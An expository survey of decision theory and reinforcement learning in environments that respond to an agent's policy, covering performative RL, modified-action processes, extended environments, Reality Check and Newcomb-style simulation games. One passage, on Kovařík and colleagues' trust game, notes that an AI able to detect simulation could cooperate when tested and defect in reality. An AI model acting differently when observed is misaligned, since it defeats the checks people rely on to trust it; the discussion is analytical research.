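Suppose Halpern's predictor takes ten samples and puts the money in the blue box only if all ten are red. This happens with probability p¹⁰, which varies continuously with p. The ratifiable policy has p¹⁰ = 1/2, or p ≈ 0.93, and is worth $500. The best policy has p ≈ 0.80 and is worth about $736. With sampling, both policies exist again, though they still differ. The response gets steeper as the number of samples grows.

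Some environments can read the probability directly, contrary to the argument's assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. The schools can see the model's predicted probabilities, so they don't need to sample.

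### Policies that change the world they are deployed in

Schools that respond to predictions are a case of *performative prediction*, in which using a predictive model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea from predictive models to agents. When a learner deploys a policy π, its environment becomes a Markov decision process M(π), whose transitions and rewards depend on π. Users of a recommender system, for example, change their habits in response to its recommendations.

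Write V(π′ in M(π)) for the value of running policy π′ in the world that has adapted to π. Mandal and colleagues define two goals:

```
performatively optimal:  π maximises V(π in M(π))
performatively stable:   no π′ has V(π′ in M(π)) > V(π in M(π))
```

A performatively stable policy is a best response to the environment it produces. Stability is nearly the same as ratifiability, since a policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable. Mandal and colleagues distinguish their model from Bell and colleagues' by saying that random responses don't lead to a notion of equilibrium. That seems mistaken, because a ratifiable policy is an equilibrium once the random responses are averaged.

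A stable policy need not be optimal. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and action b gives 1/2 + εθ, for some small positive ε. The only stable policy is θ = 0, which gives an average reward of 1/2 per step. With θ = 1/4, the average is higher, at 1/2 + ε/8.

Their method for finding a stable policy is *repeated retraining*: deploy a policy, let the world adapt, find the best policy for the adapted world, deploy that one, and so on. In Death in Damascus, plain retraining never ends. Deploying "stay" brings Death to Damascus, so the learner switches to "flee", and Death follows. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared long-run frequencies of each state and action, which favours mixing. In Death in Damascus, if λ is large enough to keep p between 0 and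 1, retraining then gives:

```
new p = 1/2 − (10/λ)(old p − 1/2)
```

With λ = 20, p goes from 1 to 0.25, then 0.625, then 0.4375, and converges to 1/2. With λ below 10, p keeps oscillating unless it starts at exactly 1/2. By the general theorem, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if the world's response is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its change is at most a fixed multiple of the change in policy, and the penalty is large compared with that multiple. However, the penalty changes which policy retraining converges to. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 20, retraining ends at p = 0.375 instead of the ratifiable p = 0.

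*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that seeks the optimal policy instead. It compares the values of slightly different policies, measuring each after the world has adapted to it, and moves towards the better ones. In Newcomb's problem, this comparison shows that value rises with p. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm converges in polynomial time, but only if the world responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a term that rewards randomness outweighs the world's response.

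In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), each new environment depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) studies several agents that learn at once.

When the environment responds strongly, even finding a stable point can be intractable. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, for predictive models, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even when the response is only slightly stronger than the level at which retraining is sure to converge.

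If the response jumps, a stable point may not exist. Farina and Perdomo discuss an example in which a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by drawing a model at random from a set of models before each deployment. Here, one could deploy θ = 1/2 half the time and a θ just above 1/2 the other half. Both outcomes are then equally common, and the best single prediction is 1/2, so the mixture is almost exactly stable. They prove that approximately stable mixtures exist however the world responds, and that standard learning algorithms find them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that under the older, stricter conditions, one can turn such a mixture into a single stable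 model.

A mixture of policies differs from a single policy that randomises its actions, because the environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture. In Death in Damascus, drawing "always stay" or "always flee" with equal probability is worth 0 if Death learns which was drawn, while the single policy with p = 1/2 is worth 5.

Even mixtures may not be enough for agents that act over several steps. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves this with a "survival chain". In its simplest form, an agent must get through two stages to earn anything, and picks action 1 or action 2 at each. Only action 1 is safe in world A and only action 2 is safe in world B, and an unsafe action ends the run. The environment becomes whichever world the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

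No policy survives with probability above 1/4, which flipping a coin at both stages achieves. But in the worlds that any mixture produces, always playing 1 would have survived every A and always playing 2 would have survived every B, so one of the two would have survived at least half the time. The learner therefore always has a better reply, and no mixture is stable. This depends on having two stages, because with a single stage the deployed policy could also survive half the time.

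Mandal shows that a weaker property, *local* stability, is always achievable. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so a policy can be locally stable even if changing several of its choices together would improve it.

### Actions that someone else can change

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a *modified-action Markov decision process*, in which the action that happens may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor blocks it or a robot's motor is damaged. In state s, action a happens with probability P_A(a | π, s), which can depend on the entire policy π. The policy affects the next state and the reward only through the action that happens.

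Modifying the agent's actions never raises the best achievable value, because the executed actions always follow some policy that was already available in the unmodified process. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy changes the reward for each action.

One can rewrite a modified-action process as a Newcomblike one by letting T and R ignore the chosen action and draw another from P_A. All choices in a state are then equally good once the policy is fixed, so every policy is ratifiable, and Theorem 2 rules nothing out. Langlois and Everitt get sharper results because their learners record the action that happened:

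- Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. It converges to the best policy for the process without modifications, as long as every action still happens infinitely often in every state.
- A version of the Sarsa algorithm that uses the next action that actually happens takes future modifications into account, but ignores the modification of the current action.
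- Direct search over whole policies, scored by total reward, takes all modifications into account.

The three approaches have the same solutions in an ordinary Markov decision process, but here the Sarsa version may have no solution. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. If the policy gives action 3 a probability of exactly 1, the environment substitutes action 2. At any lower probability, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always take it. Once the policy always takes it, its estimated value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 is better. As with Halpern's boxes, the problem is caused by a discontinuity where a probability reaches 1.

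### Opponents who choose their best reply

Game theory models responses to a policy with the *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its best reply. Anagnostides and colleagues note that performatively optimal points correspond to the leader's solution, while stable points correspond to Nash equilibria, in which each side replies to the other's current behaviour.

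For both Bell and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues, the environment's response can be any function of the policy, including an irrational one, so the environment doesn't need to have goals. Bell and colleagues think this suits human drivers around a self-driving car, because most people don't reason well about rare disasters such as crashes and rely on simplified ideas of how the car behaves.

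Best replies also tend to jump as the policy changes, which the continuity assumption rules out. Suppose Newcomb's predictor wins a prize for guessing correctly, and so fills the second box whenever p is at least 1/2. For those values of p, the policy is worth 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p. The best choice is p = 1/2, worth 12.5, compared with 10 for always taking one box. If the predictor instead leaves the box empty at exactly 1/2, no best policy exists, because the agent can always gain by moving p closer to 1/2. The best choice is p = 1 against the sampling predictor of Bell and colleagues, and also against Nozick's being, who leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

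## Environments that respond to choices the agent never faces

The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues can simulate the agent on any history, even one that the agent's actions rule out, and base the next percept on what the simulated agent does. Several of these environments have simple rules that ordinary learning algorithms fail to learn.

### Tempting Button

On each turn of *Tempting Button*, the agent enters a room, which has a button with probability 25%. If there is a button, pushing it earns a reward of 1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment takes the history so far, changes the latest observation from "no button" to "button", and simulates the agent on the altered history. The real agent gets −1 if the simulated agent pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

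Pushing a button always pays more than not pushing it, and it has no later consequences. But over many turns, the averages are:

```
always push:   0.25 · 1    + 0.75 · (−1) = −0.5
never push:    0.25 · (−1) + 0.75 · 1    = +0.5
```

In general, an agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p per turn.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns each, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values, and DQN estimates them with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly, using value estimates. Setting each algorithm's score equal to 0.5 − p gives a rough estimate of p, the fraction of turns on which it pushed.

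| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

PPO's better score probably doesn't reflect insight. An agent that pushes at random half the time would score 0, so a slow learner does better here than a fast one. PPO was also by far the weakest of the four across a larger set of extended environments.

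The algorithms fail to learn the rule because of how they assign credit. In the record, pushing earns 1 and not pushing earns −1 in rooms with a button, and no action earns more than any other in rooms without one. Nothing in the record connects the pushes in one kind of room to the penalties in the other, and the real agent has no memory of the simulation. In Bell and colleagues' terms, every ratifiable policy pushes every button, because pushing earns 2 more than not pushing whatever the policy is. Their convergence theorem covers value-based learners such as Q-learning but not A2C or PPO, though these also credit rewards to the actions that came before them.

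An agent can earn 0.5 per turn without discovering the rule, even if, as Alexander and colleagues suggest, it could discover the rule only by considering what it would do if there were a button. Suppose an agent pushes every button for 1,000 turns, pushes none for the next 1,000, and then sticks with whichever habit earned more. The simulated agent follows the same schedule, so the first stretch averages about −0.5 per turn and the second about 0.5. Comparing these two averages is enough for the agent to settle on not pushing.

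### Ignoring rewards and reversing history

Another environment rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. After each action, it simulates the agent on the same history with every reward changed to 0. The real agent gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the simulated agent's, and −1 otherwise. Alexander and colleagues call this seemingly paradoxical, since an agent that understands the environment could say, "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so."

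The environment itself only compares two actions, so its verdict is never ambiguous. Suppose an agent has two levers and starts with the left one. If its last pull earned 1, it repeats the pull, and otherwise it switches levers:

1. On the first turn there are no rewards to erase. The real and simulated agents both pull left, so the agent earns 1.
2. The real agent pulls left again because left paid. The simulated agent, whose first pull earned 0, switches to right. The agent gets −1.
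3. Both agents now switch to right, because neither history ends in a reward of 1. The agent earns 1, and the cycle starts again.

This agent alternates between 1 and −1 forever and averages 0. An agent that always pulls the left lever earns 1 every time.

Alexander and colleagues also implemented two other interpretations of "reward the agent for ignoring rewards". One counts only positive rewards as rewards. The other compares the agent's nth action with the nth action it would take in a world where every reward is 0. The simulated agent in that world has chosen all of its own past actions, whereas the altered history in the main version keeps the real agent's actions, including those it would never have taken without the rewards.

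The *reversed-history* environment pays 1 if the agent's action is what it would have done if everything so far had happened in the opposite order, and −1 otherwise. Alexander and colleagues compare this to training a person to speak backwards. The person might learn to do it, but would still experience time as moving forwards and hear their own speech as backwards. They leave open whether people could learn to act as if time were reversed. An agent can get a perfect score without this ability by always taking the same action, or by following any policy that depends only on how many turns have passed, since reversing a history doesn't change its length.

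### How the environment simulates the agent

In the formal definition, an agent is a function that takes an entire history and returns an action. Practical learning programs instead keep a memory, such as a table of values or the weights of a neural network, and have two operations: *act*, which takes the latest observation and returns an action, and *train*, which updates the memory after each step. To find out what such a program would do after a hypothetical history, one must first train it on that history, and doing this to the real agent would change it.

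Alexander and colleagues therefore give the environment a way to make untrained copies of the agent. The reward-ignoring environment needs only one copy, which it trains alongside the real agent:

```
class IgnoringRewards:
    def __init__(self, make_agent):
        self.copy = make_agent()

    def step(self, action):
        expected = self.copy.act(0)        # the only observation is 0
        reward = 1 if action == expected else -1
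        self.copy.train(0, action, 0, 0)   # reward recorded as 0
        return reward, 0
```

*train* takes the previous observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The copy receives the real agent's actions but a reward of 0 each time, so it always has the memory the real agent would have had after the altered history. Each turn requires one extra action and one extra training step.

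Alexander and colleagues first wrote their library directly from the formal definition, but it ran slowly. They were able to convert 23 of its 25 environments to the faster form, but not the reversed-history environment or the one based on déjà vu. Each turn adds a new percept and action to the beginning of the reversed history, and a learner's behaviour can depend on the order of its training, so the environment has to train a new copy from scratch every turn. This takes about five billion training steps over 100,000 turns. The déjà vu environment inserts new events into the middle of the history.

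The method also requires two copies of an agent to behave identically if they have had identical training within the same run of the program. Alexander and colleagues call such agents *semi-deterministic*. If copies of an agent read and write a common file, for example, a simulation can change the behaviour of the agent it is meant to predict. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) describes a subtler failure, which occurs when an agent picks random actions using a shared random-number generator. Each pick advances the generator, so when the environment runs the policy again to see what the agent would have done, the policy gets different random numbers and may choose a different action for reasons unrelated to the hypothetical situation. One solution is to have all copies read from a fixed list of random numbers drawn in advance.

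Sharing random numbers can also change what a learner finds out. In a version of Newcomb's problem by Alexander and colleagues, a copy of the agent serves as the predictor, and standard learners quickly learn to take only the second box, whereas the value-based learners of Bell and colleagues drift towards taking both. The difference probably arises because the copy shares the agent's random numbers and so predicts even its experiments. Taking one box then always yields $1,000,000 and taking both always yields $1,000, which an ordinary learner can easily learn. The predictor of Bell and colleagues makes a separate random draw from the policy, so an agent that usually takes one box usually gets an extra $1,000 when it experiments with taking both.

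### The Reality Check transformation

Call a history *possible* for a deterministic agent if every action in it is the one that the agent would have taken at that point. Alexander and colleagues define the *Reality Check* of an agent π as follows:

```
if h is possible for π:    π_RC(h) = π(h)
otherwise:                 π_RC(h) = π(first percept of h)
```

The new agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If so, it acts as π would; otherwise it "freezes", repeating its first action from then on. The paper compares the agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and wonders how they got there.

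The transformation provably does not change how the agent responds to histories it can actually meet. An agent's real history contains only actions that it chose, so that history is always possible, and π_RC never freezes in reality unless π would have repeated that action anyway. π and π_RC therefore produce the same history in any action-dependent environment. Applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once. The check can use the actions of either π or π_RC with the same result, because the two agents agree at every step up to the first action that doesn't fit.

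In an extended environment, however, π and π_RC can receive different rewards, because the environment may simulate them on impossible histories. In the reward-ignoring environment, the lever-pulling agent pulls left on the second turn because left was rewarded, but without rewards it would have pulled right. From the third turn on, the history with the rewards erased is impossible, so the simulated π_RC freezes and pulls left. The environment then gives 1 for left and −1 for right. The real agent pulls right on the third turn and gets −1, then switches to left and gets 1 on every later turn. A Q-learner also benefits, because it eventually does something it wouldn't have done without rewards.

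The checked agent pulls left because left is rewarded, so it isn't really ignoring rewards in any ordinary sense. It gets full marks only because its simulated copy has stopped doing anything complicated.

Reality Check makes no difference in Tempting Button. The altered history differs from the real one only in its latest observation, so every action in it is still one the agent would have taken. Reality Check also makes no difference in the version of the reward-ignoring environment that simulates the agent in a world without rewards, because the simulated agent chose every action in its history.

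### Two sets of experiments

In a preprint from October 2021, Alexander and colleagues first tested Reality Check on 25 extended environments. They added an *opposite* of each one, with every reward multiplied by −1, so that a semi-deterministic agent that ignores its environment scores 0 overall. Each agent ran for 100,000 steps in each environment and each opposite, with five random seeds. The agent called "Simple" takes the first action on its list that has never led to a negative reward after the current observation. If every action has, it takes the first one on the list.

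| Agent | Original score | Score with Reality Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

Reality Check raised the scores of all four standard algorithms, PPO's by far the most. Alexander and colleagues warn against ranking the algorithms by these scores, because they tested each one with only one choice of settings.

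The version published in November 2022 replaces this experiment with a harder one, because the 25 environments are so simple that an unintelligent agent can do well in them by luck. The new test combines extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The setup is like giving a player two joysticks that control the cart in the same way. In the reward-ignoring version, the player gets the usual reward for balancing the pole, but is penalized for using a different joystick from the one they would have used if all past rewards had been 0. A second version penalizes the player for departing from what a copy with half the learning rate would have done.

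Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO, with and without Reality Check, for 10,000 episodes in each version, using 10 random seeds. They present the results as learning curves and report that Reality Check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions. This is good evidence that the mechanism works with a real task attached. But both versions rely on simulated histories that are often impossible for the agent. The theory predicts an improvement in such cases, so the experiment doesn't show how Reality Check would do in extended environments generally.

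### Does a high score show self-reflection?

Alexander and colleagues define a self-reflective agent as one that acts partly on considerations of its own hypothetical behaviour. They propose to measure this ability by adapting Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence:

```
Υ_ext(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in the extended environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The sum covers computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward is between −1 and 1. Tempting Button and the others would need discounting to qualify. Nobody can calculate Υ_ext exactly, because K is not computable. K also depends on the programming language, and one can contrive some languages in which Reality Check raises an agent's score and others in which it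 lowers it. The latter could give more weight to environments that simulate the agent on impossible histories and penalize it for freezing. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments unnatural and expect a natural language to give them less weight, but they acknowledge that no one knows what makes a language natural.

The argument that good average performance requires self-reflection starts with a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players who look inside have an advantage over those who don't. In an extended environment, the rules depend on the agent itself, so an agent that examines itself should have a similar advantage. The environment's responses would often seem random to other agents.

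The box argument shows that looking can help, but a player might also learn enough from the rewards without looking, as the Simple agent seems to do. It had the highest score in the first experiment, ahead of every standard algorithm, and it has no representation of its own hypothetical behaviour. In the reward-ignoring environment with two actions, it takes its first action forever and earns 1 every turn. In the opposite environment, the first action gets −1, so it switches to the second. The simulated copy, which has never had a negative reward, keeps choosing the first. From then on, the agent and its copy always choose differently, which earns 1 every turn in that environment. The agent has nearly perfect scores in both environments, so including opposites doesn't solve the problem. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the library's lack of sophistication. That explanation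 is reasonable, but it means these scores can't be taken as measurements of self-reflection.

Alexander and colleagues describe Reality Check's check of past actions as inherently self-reflective, and by their definition it is. But the check never affects what the agent does in reality. It improves the score because it gives the agent a simple, fixed response to impossible histories, and any other program with the same responses would score the same, whether or not it checked anything. The same is true of Υ_ext as a whole, because it includes only policy-dependent environments, which can't distinguish programs that behave identically. A high score is therefore evidence about a program's policy, and to conclude that the program reflects on itself, one must also show that no feasible program could have such a good policy without reflecting. That might be true for a large and varied enough set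 of environments, but neither experiment comes close to testing it.

Some agents do reflect by design. Alexander and Pedersen consider computer-game characters that are penalized for reacting to a player they are supposed to treat as invisible. A guard, for example, should ignore the player unless the treasure is in danger. Before choosing an action, their modified agent works out what it would do if the player were erased from the scene and attaches the answer to its observation. They argue informally that this should help the agent learn when the penalty applies. They also prove that the unmodified agent takes the same actions and receives the same rewards if the environment attaches the answer instead.

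But this kind of self-knowledge would not be enough in Tempting Button. Suppose that a Q-learner in a room without a button could see whether it would push if there were one. It could then predict its reward perfectly, including any penalty, but no action in that room would change the reward. In rooms with a button, pushing would still earn more than not pushing, so the learner would keep pushing. To do better, it would have to use its self-knowledge to choose between policies. The agent that tries each habit for 1,000 turns makes that choice without any self-knowledge.

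A high score could also reflect social skill. Alexander points out in *Extended subdomains* that measures favouring simple environments give almost no weight to any environment with an intelligent opponent written into it, because such an environment is complex. An extended environment can avoid this problem by using a copy of the agent as the opponent, which adds intelligence without adding much to the environment's own program. The copy need not behave like the agent, because the environment can train it differently. In one of Alexander's examples, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice after every move. An agent might win by considering what it would do with the extra training, or it might just study the copy's past throws, as it would with any other opponent. Alexander doesn't know how to separate the social environments from the rest.

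## When dependence on the policy reduces to dependence on history

Some environments defined in terms of the agent's policy can be defined without it. A *reduction* replaces a policy-dependent environment with an action-dependent one that gives every history the same probability as the original does, for every policy in some stated class. A reduction always exists for a single policy, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens under any other policy. Only some environments have a reduction that works for all policies. Changing what counts as one of the agent's decisions can often still turn the others into ordinary decision problems.

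### One agent at a time

Take a policy-dependent environment μ and fix one policy, π₀. Define:

```
μ₀(e | h) = μ(e | π₀, h)
```

Since π₀ is now a constant, μ₀ depends only on the history. When π₀ runs in μ₀, each factor in the product formula is the same as in μ, so each history has the same probability in both environments.

Any policy other than π₀ earns in μ₀ what it would earn if the environment kept responding to π₀. Suppose π₀ takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem, where the first box holds 5 and the second holds 10 when full. The second box is always full in μ₀, so a policy of taking both boxes earns 15 there, but only 5 in μ. In Tempting Button, let π₀ be the policy of never pushing. Rooms without a button then always pay 1 in μ₀, so always pushing earns 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 per turn there, but −0.5 in μ.

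Bell and colleagues describe an experiment that would make this mistake. Each day, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random. The other drivers don't know which, so they treat the car the same way every day. The experiment therefore compares the two styles with the other drivers' behaviour fixed at their response to an even mixture. Careful driving presumably does better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often. Journeys become longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

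Freezing also limits what an agent can learn from its own record, because μ₀ fits that record exactly as well as μ does. This is true even if the agent experiments. The agent that pushes every button for 1,000 turns and none for the next 1,000 is still following a single policy, and its record also fits an environment in which the reward in rooms without a button happens to change from −1 to 1 after turn 1,000. The agent can prefer the policy-dependent explanation because it is simpler, but the data don't rule out the other one. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, complains that work on decision theory tends to separate learning a model of the world from deciding what to do given the model. That separation causes trouble here because two models that fit the same record lead to opposite habits.

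### A test for all policies at once

Let C be a class of policies, and say that a policy *reaches* ha (the history h followed by the action a) if ha has positive probability when that policy runs in μ. A reduction for C exists exactly when any two policies π and π′ in C that both reach ha face the same next percept there:

```
μ(e | π, ha) = μ(e | π′, ha)    for every percept e
```

The condition also applies to the empty history. Every policy reaches it, so the first percept must have the same probabilities under every policy.

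The condition is also necessary. Suppose that an action-dependent environment ν is a reduction for C, and that π and π′ in C both reach ha. Under π, the probability of hae divided by the probability of ha is μ(e | π, ha) in μ and ν(e | ha) in ν. Each history has the same probability in both environments, so μ(e | π, ha) = ν(e | ha). The same argument applies to π′, so μ(e | π, ha) = μ(e | π′, ha) = ν(e | ha).

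To see that it is sufficient, build ν as follows:

1. If some policy in C reaches ha, let ν(e | ha) be μ(e | π, ha) for any such policy π. By the condition, it doesn't matter which.
2. If no policy in C reaches ha, choose any probabilities for the next percept.
3. The first percept now has the same probability in ν as in μ. Suppose that some history h does too, under a policy π in C. If its probability is zero, so is that of every continuation. Otherwise, multiplying by π(a | h) gives ha the same probability in both environments. If π reaches ha, the next percept also has the same probability in both, and if it doesn't, hae has probability zero in both.

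The next percept may depend on the policy only through what the history already shows about the policy. For deterministic policies, the history shows the actions taken so far. An environment can therefore predict an action and secretly respond beforehand, as long as the agent sees no effect until it has taken that action.

Two environments from earlier sections fail the test even for deterministic policies. The one that rewards a response to an impossible history fails at the first percept. Tempting Button fails in the first room without a button, where two agents that both wait get different rewards if one would have pushed a button and the other would not.

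### Newcomb's problem under the test

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees closed boxes, acts and then gets the money. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the class contains only the two deterministic policies. Only one policy reaches the action "take the second box", and only the other reaches "take both". No two policies ever reach the same action, so the test is passed trivially. The reduction pays $1,000,000 after the first action and $1,000 after the second, as if the being filled the box last. A predictor who foresees either action with a fixed accuracy passes as well. (If the agent could see into the second box, the first percept would already depend on the policy, and there would be no reduction.)

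The test fails when the predictor reads probabilities. Suppose the agent takes only the second box with probability p, and the predictor fills that box with probability p. Policies with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 both reach "take only the second box", but the box is full 50% of the time under the first policy and 90% of the time under the second. No reduction exists for any class that contains a randomising policy and at least one other, because a randomising policy reaches both actions and so shares an action with every other policy.

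Still, the substitute environment, which fills the box last, gives each policy the same expected reward as the original problem. With prizes of 10 and 5, it pays 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so a policy that takes one box with probability p is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. In the original, the agent sometimes gets 0 or 15, which never happens in the substitute, but these two outcomes are equally likely and their effects on the average cancel out. The substitute is therefore enough for choosing the best p. It doesn't work for a value-based learner, which estimates each action separately, because taking both boxes pays 5 less than taking one in the substitute but 5 more in the original.

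An action-dependent environment can't reproduce even the average payoffs in Death in Damascus. With a single decision, a policy's value in such an environment is linear in p, whereas its value in Death in Damascus is 20p(1 − p).

Randomising prevents the reduction only if the predictor can't foresee the outcome. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals an agent's probabilities, from *pure-strategy simulation*, which reveals the action it will actually take. A player facing a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gains nothing from mixed-strategy simulation, but wins every time with pure-strategy simulation. If Newcomb's predictor foresees the actual action, the box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box, whatever p is.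 The reduction then covers all policies, including randomised ones.

The distinction can decide whether two parties cooperate. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot or walk out. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, it steals her money. Suppose that she always simulates the robot first and then does what is best for her:

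- If she learns the robot's action, cooperating earns Bob $20,000 and defecting earns him nothing, whatever the robot's policy. From the robot's side, Alice is an action-dependent environment.
- If she learns only the probabilities, she lends whenever the robot cooperates with probability at least 5/6, the point where she breaks even. Defecting then earns Bob $100,000 under some policies and nothing under others, so the test fails.

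When Alice can choose whether to simulate Bob's robot but loses some payoff by doing so, Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time. Alice then gains nothing from lending and can't make up the loss from simulating, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. If she can learn the action itself at a small enough loss, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than when she walks out.

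### Making the choice of policy the first action

When the test fails, one can treat the choice of a policy as an action that the agent takes before the first percept. The chosen policy π then determines everything the agent does afterwards. The next percept still has probability μ(e | π, h), but π is now the first entry in the history, so the environment depends only on the history. This works for every policy-dependent environment, including those that respond to impossible histories. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads probabilities, the agent's first action is to pick p. This action is worth 5 + 5p, so the agent picks p = 1.

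An agent that chooses a whole policy at once has an enormous number of options. Suppose there are two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps. A policy specifies an action for every history that ends in a percept, and there are 2 + 8 + 32 + … + 2¹⁹ = 699,050 such histories, so there are 2^699,050 deterministic policies. Most of these differ from some other policy only in what they do after histories that the agent's earlier actions rule out. If these differences don't affect the environment, the agent only has to choose one action for each sequence of percepts. There are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences, which leaves 2^2046 options, a number with 616 digits. An agent that chooses step by step never compares more than two actions at once.

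The rewritten problem also assumes that the agent can bind itself. The agent chooses freely only once, at the start, whereas in Newcomb's story it chooses while standing in front of the boxes. If it could pick a policy at the start and still act freely afterwards, it would pick "take only the second box", wait for the being to fill that box, and then take both. The environment would then be responding to the policy the agent announced, which need not be the one it follows.

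Rewriting the problem with an added step doesn't settle the dispute between the two decision theories. A causal decision theorist can agree that an agent should pick one-boxing at that step, because the choice causes the box to be full, but will still advise an agent that never had such a step to take both boxes. The theories still disagree about whether an agent should act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act.

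Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn their action in advance. If someone subsidises the simulation so that its cost is negative, the player who can simulate always does. The simulated player then in effect moves first, like the leader in a Stackelberg game, by committing to a single action.

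If simulation has a real cost, the simulator uses it only some of the time. In the paper's example, Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. Simulating the AI first costs Alice $7,000. In one equilibrium, she simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble has it defect 7% of the time. On average, this leaves Alice $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 better off than if she had turned the offer down.

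These results assume that the AI either can't tell when Alice is simulating it or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it, which is the same trick as picking one policy and following another.

### Simulations as decisions of the agent

Another way to handle a predictor that simulates the agent is to count the simulation as one of the agent's own decisions. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs the policy once and fills the second box if the run takes only that box. The agent then makes two decisions, and the payoff depends only on the resulting actions:

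| Simulated choice | Real choice | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second box | Only the second box | 10 | p² |
| Only the second box | Both boxes | 15 | p(1 − p) |
| Both boxes | Only the second box | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 5 | (1 − p)² |

The average is 5 + 5p, as before, and nothing in the table refers to the policy except through the actions it produces.

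The agent must be unable to tell the simulated decision from the real one, and it must not remember the simulated decision when it makes the real one. Alexander and colleagues raise the problem of memory when they consider imitating an extended environment by rewinding an ordinary one. One could send the agent along one path, then rewind the environment and send the agent along another, but the agent would remember the first path, and that memory might change what it does on the second.

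In game theory, a decision problem has *imperfect recall* if the agent at some point loses information it had earlier. Decision points that the agent can't tell apart form an *information set*, and its policy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, at every point in the set. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997).

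### The absent-minded driver

A driver in a bar is planning his way home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth:

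```
V(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²
```

Always exiting has an expected value of 0, always continuing has 1, and deciding by a fair coin flip has 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which has an expected value of 4/3.

The driver has to randomise separately at each intersection. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed it all night, he would either always exit or always continue, and his average payoff would be at most 1. Similarly, a simulation and the real agent can act differently only if they draw separate random numbers.

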